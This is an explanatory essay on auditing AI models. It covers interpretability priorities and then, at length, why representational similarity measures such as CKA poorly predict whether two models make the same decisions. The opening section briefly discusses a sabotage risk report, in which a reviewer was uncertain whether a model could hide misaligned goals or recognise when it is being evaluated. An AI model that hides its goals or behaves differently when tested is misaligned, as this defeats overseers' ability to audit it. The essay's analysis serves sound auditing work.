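### What developers, reviewers and the law expect

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The audit of Opus 4.6 doesn't show how close this is, because the researchers can't count the problems they missed. To make such counting possible, Anthropic released AuditBench in March 2026, a set of 56 models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours.

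*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to the less ambitious goal of solving practical safety problems on which it can measure progress. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models that act over many steps and reason at length. Under those conditions, an NLA also becomes too slow to use on every token.

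Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a growing number of incidents need explaining. Another is that written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes increase the need for evidence from activations, but they don't make that evidence more accurate.

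Developers use such evidence as one part of a broader argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 bases its argument on experience with earlier models, the alignment tests, and the claim that the model could not have undermined those tests. Evaluation awareness falls under that last claim. METR reviewed the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, evaluation awareness was METR's main concern about the alignment tests, and METR rated its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 can't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

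Events after a model's release can affect a risk estimate more than any reading of its unspoken reasoning beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must test them before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, state their accuracy in the instructions for use, and monitor them afterwards. The Act doesn't require anyone to read activations. A bank could include a finding from a probe or an NLA in its file, but the finding would help meet the testing requirement only if the bank connected it to an error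 rate in the system's decisions.

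## Comparing models by representational similarity

The audits described so far examine one model at a time. When a bank replaces a model whose faults it has learned over years of use, it could take a shortcut by measuring how closely the new model's activations resemble the old one's. If they are very similar, the bank may assume that the new model will make the same decisions. This assumption may look safer than it is because probes often keep working after a model update.

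*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 measures for comparing activations. It distinguishes representational similarity (of activations) from functional similarity (of outputs) and concludes that the two can't generally be expected to correlate.

### Computing linear CKA

One of the most widely used measures is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Run both models on the same inputs and store one activation per input from a chosen layer of each model. Put the old model's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input, and the new model's in a matrix Y. Subtract each column's average so that every column averages zero. Then

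CKA = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY||)

Here Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and ||·|| is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX pairs a column of Y with a column of X and is large when the two rise and fall together across the inputs. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

In effect, the formula measures whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The two models' activations can therefore have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating, shifting or rescaling all of a model's activations together doesn't change the score.

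Suppose that two models each represent four loan applications with two numbers.

| Application | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

Every column already averages zero. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm √(36² + 4²) = √1312, and the denominator is 1312. In YᵀX, the models' first columns match, which gives an entry of 36. Their second columns match on two applications and are opposite on the other two, which gives 0. The remaining entries are also 0. CKA is therefore 36² / 1312 = 1296 / 1312, or about 0.99.

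### High similarity with different decisions

If both models approve an application when its second number is positive, the old model approves applications 1 and 3 and the new model approves 1 and 4. They disagree on half of the applications despite a CKA of 0.99. The decision depends only on the second number, but CKA gives the first number 3⁴ = 81 times as much weight, because the first number is three times as large and the formula squares products that are already squares.

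Even a CKA of 1 doesn't guarantee the same decisions, because CKA leaves out the weights that turn activations into an output. Suppose the old and new models have identical activations, so CKA is 1. The old model has output weights (0, 1), so it approves an application when the second activation is positive. The new model has output weights (0, −1), so it approves when that activation is negative. The models therefore make opposite decisions on all four applications. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pair, but fine-tuning only a model's final layer can change many of its decisions while leaving the CKA of every earlier layer at 1.

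CKA can also be high when two models differ only on rare inputs. Suppose an old and a new model each represent 10,000 applications with a single number per application, either 1 or −1, and approve those with a 1. The old model gives half of them a 1. The new model gives the same numbers except on the ten applications that mention a minority congregation, where it has the opposite sign (five in each direction, so the average stays at zero). With one number per input, CKA is the square of the correlation between the models' numbers. The correlation is (9,990 − 10) / 10,000 = 0.998, so CKA is 0.996. This rounds to 1.00, yet the models disagree on all ten of those applications. If the test set had contained no such applications, CKA would have been exactly 1.

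### Testing similarity measures against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether such failures matter in trained networks by comparing similarity with measured differences in behaviour. They chose the most accurate of a collection of networks or layers as a reference and calculated the distance between its activations and those of each of the others. They then correlated these distances with the differences in accuracy.

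Besides CKA, they tested two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. PWCCA finds weighted sums of each model's activations that correlate across the two models, and averages the correlations. The table shows rank correlations between distance and accuracy gap for versions of BERT.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
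| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer and pretraining run | Sentiment, with a probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Share of the activation deleted, and pretraining run | Sentiment, with a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Unfamiliar sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

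The HANS result is the most encouraging for the bank, because distances calculated from ordinary sentences gave some indication of how accurate the models would be on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and this wide range probably made the differences easier to detect.

The last two rows cover a challenge set of 100 models, made by combining ten pretraining runs with ten fine-tuning runs. Ding and colleagues say in their introduction that no measure did better than chance on this set. Their detailed results support this most clearly for the numerical test, where the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. If you picked two of these models, the one closer to the reference by CKA would also be closer in numerical accuracy about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted images, the correlations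 were no better, at 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

One reason may be that small parts of an activation have little influence on CKA, as in the four loan applications. Ding and colleagues deleted the directions along which BERT's last-layer activations varied least, until the CKA distance from the original exceeded the distance between two separately trained models. They had to delete 97% of the directions. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

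Newer measures do somewhat better. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) combined several layers of each network before comparing the networks, and reached rank correlations of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numerical reasoning. Even 0.41 leaves most of the differences in accuracy unexplained. The paper's table seems to swap the labels of its two kinds of correlation, judging by the figures it repeats from Ding and colleagues.

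### When small choices change the answer

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a larger benchmark with 24 measures. For each type of network and dataset, they trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, giving 45 pairs. They tested whether pairs with more similar activations also gave more similar outputs. Comparing outputs is a finer test than comparing accuracy, because two models that are each 90% accurate could still disagree on 20% of inputs. The table gives rank correlations between similarity of activations and similarity of predicted probabilities for one example from each field.

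| Measure | Graph network | BERT | Image classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard (shared nearest neighbours) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Procrustes, activations scaled to equal size | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes, without this scaling | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that, given two pairs of models, the pair with the higher CKA also has the more similar outputs about two-thirds of the time. The two versions of Procrustes differ only in how they prepare the activations, but one had the highest correlation in the table for the graph network and the other had a negative correlation. An auditor who tried several measures and reported the best would overstate how well it works, as would one who did the same with probes. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh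 for graphs.

ReSi also includes a test closer to what an auditor worries about. The researchers trained groups of models on data containing an artificial clue to the right answer, which was more reliable for some groups than for others. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for the graph network and the image classifier but only 0.38 for BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64. CKA was therefore a poor guide to whether two BERT models relied on the same shortcut.

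### Disagreement that starts in the output weights

Image classifiers trained to resist tiny alterations designed to fool them provide a real counterpart to the opposite-weights example. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared such models at several levels of robustness. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more robust models had activations more similar to each other just before the output, but their predictions agreed less often.

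For the most robust models, they also calculated similarity separately for images on which two models agreed and images on which the models disagreed. CKA and two other global measures gave higher similarity on the images where the models disagreed. Jaccard similarity, which compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, was lower on those images, but typically by less than one neighbour.

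The researchers then removed each model's output layer and trained a new one on the same activations. In most cases, the models with new output layers agreed with each other more often than the originals had, even though they were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the output weights, which CKA on the earlier activations does not measure. Similarity rose less consistently with robustness on two smaller image datasets, so the pattern may not be general.

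*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a more favourable result. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. The opposite-weights pair would be an exception if each model kept its own output weights. Models with similar accuracy can also still make different decisions. The paper also finds that models with dissimilar representations often perform equally well, so a low similarity score doesn't prove that a new model will behave differently.

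Model stitching tests compatibility more directly. A researcher joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer, then checks how well the combined network performs. This test can also mislead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses networks that relied on different visual clues but still worked well when stitched together. Similarly, a bank might stitch a model that relies on income to one that relies on postcode. If income and postcode are correlated in the test data, the joining layer could learn to translate one into the other, and the stitched model would work until it received applications from high earners in poor areas.

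To detect such differences, Athanasiadis and colleagues train the joining layer on artificial images that the first network represents almost exactly like the real ones. These images may lack the clues the second network relies on, so networks that rely on different clues correctly look less compatible.

Another common approach is to predict one network's activations from another's by linear regression. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on the type of solution each network had learned, rather than on whether the networks computed the same function.

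### Similarity for one input at a time

A single score for the whole test set can't show which inputs two models represent differently. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives every input its own score. For each model, the method lists how close the input is to every other input, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. In the example with 10,000 loan applications, the ten that mention a congregation would score −0.998 and all the others 0.998. The average is 0.996, the same as the CKA, but the individual scores identify the ten applications.

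Kolling and colleagues tested this on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Overall similarity was high, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The models disagreed most on the low-scoring images, and most of those were misclassified. When the researchers altered a tenth of the images, the altered ones scored lower than the rest.

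This seems to conflict with the finding that similarity was higher where robust models disagreed, but the methods and models differ. The global measures compared images only with others in the same group, whereas Kolling and colleagues compared each image with the whole test set. Their models were also ordinary classifiers, whose disagreements may come more from the activations and less from the output weights. A pointwise score can't detect disagreement caused by the output weights alone, so all four applications in the opposite-weights example would score 1.

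Low scores may also just identify hard images, on which separately trained models often disagree. Kolling and colleagues note that a model's outputs can also be used to predict which inputs it is likely to get wrong, but they do not report whether adding pointwise similarity improves on predictions from the model's confidence alone.

Pointwise scores can also show what an intervention has changed. Kolling and colleagues compared word embeddings before and after treatments meant to remove gender stereotypes. The words that changed most were gendered by definition, like "waitress", rather than by stereotype, like "nurse". Two of the treatments had mainly strengthened the gender information in words like "waitress", which registered as an improvement on the standard test.

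### Similar models cooperate better

The best evidence that similarity predicts the behaviour of current language models comes from games. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 open models in all 276 combinations, including each model with itself. In one game, a model chose a secret word starting with a given letter and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. Each pair played 26 rounds, one for each letter. According to the fitted trend, the most similar pair would make 66.2% more correct guesses than the least similar pair.

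Similar pairs also earned more in two games about sharing money and came up with less varied ideas in creative tasks. The similarity scores came from separate texts, not from the games, so they forecast behaviour in a new setting. The trend remained after accounting for differences in general ability, and similarity was a stronger predictor than model size, family or tokenizer. In a fourth game, where players guess a number based on the average of both guesses, similarity no longer had a clear effect after controlling for how far apart the players' choices were.

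A trend across pairs is little help in predicting any single guess. Suppose the least similar pair averages 9 correct guesses out of 26 and the most similar pair averages 15, a rise of two-thirds. Someone who knew only that a pair was the most similar would do best to predict a correct guess every time, and would be wrong in 11 rounds out of 26. The similarity score can't identify which 11, and a predictor based only on task difficulty has the same limitation.

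Forecasting the average for a new pair is also harder than the trend suggests. Potter and colleagues adjust separately for how well each model generally does in a game. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of similarity, but a bank wouldn't know the right adjustment for a model it had never tested. Two loan models that cooperate well also won't necessarily make good decisions, because they may share the same bias.

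### The layers and inputs behind a score

The same pair of models can get very different scores depending on which layers a researcher compares. Potter and colleagues averaged CKA over every combination of a layer from one model and a layer from the other. The highest score was 0.92, for phi-4 paired with itself, and the lowest was 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. When they instead matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, every model scored 1 with itself and the two Gemma models scored 0.288. A CKA of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher combined the layers.

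Which layers are most useful also depends on the behaviour being predicted. In the games, similarity in the first third of the layers was most strongly related to cooperation. Khandaita and Gerken found that the deepest layers best predicted output similarity in language models, while layers spread throughout the network best predicted differences in accuracy.

How similar two models appear also depends on the test inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 image datasets. Pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.76. But there were exceptions. Similarities measured on medical images, for example, matched those from almost no other dataset.

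Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models with similar representations had similar accuracy. The relation was strong for single-subject image collections, such as flowers, but weak for ImageNet and consistently weak for specialised collections, including medical ones. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on similarity measured on everyday photographs, and even similarity measured on its own scans might be a poor guide to differences in accuracy.

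### What a bank could infer

To calculate CKA, the bank has to run both models on the same applications. For a yes-or-no decision, it can then get both models' answers with little extra computation, and comparing those answers is more informative than CKA. If the models agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen recent applications, they probably disagree on at most about 0.03% of applications of that kind (at 95% confidence). A CKA of 0.99 doesn't give such a limit. The bank should also compare the models on extra applications from rare groups, since a random sample of 10,000 may include very few of them.

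Similarity may still help the bank decide which applications to examine. If the two models approve the same applicant but represent the application very differently, a small change in the application might lead them to different decisions. The bank could take the 200 applications with the lowest pointwise scores, make small changes to each that shouldn't affect the outcome, and count how often the models' decisions diverge. It should do the same for 200 random applications and for the 200 on which the models are least confident. If the low-similarity group doesn't produce more disagreements than the other two, the scores aren't worth using.

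A bank that wants to use similarity to forecast disagreement needs a record of earlier model replacements. It would have to choose the measure, layers and test applications in advance, then check whether lower similarity went with more changed decisions after release. As in the audit for bias, detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 independent replacements, and few banks have replaced a model that often. The forecast would also have to be more accurate than one based on how often the old and new models disagreed in testing.

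A new model that closely agrees with a trusted model also shares its mistakes. If the old model rejected some applicants because they mentioned a congregation, a new model that matches it perfectly will reject them too. This bias would show up only in a direct test for it, not in a comparison of the two models.
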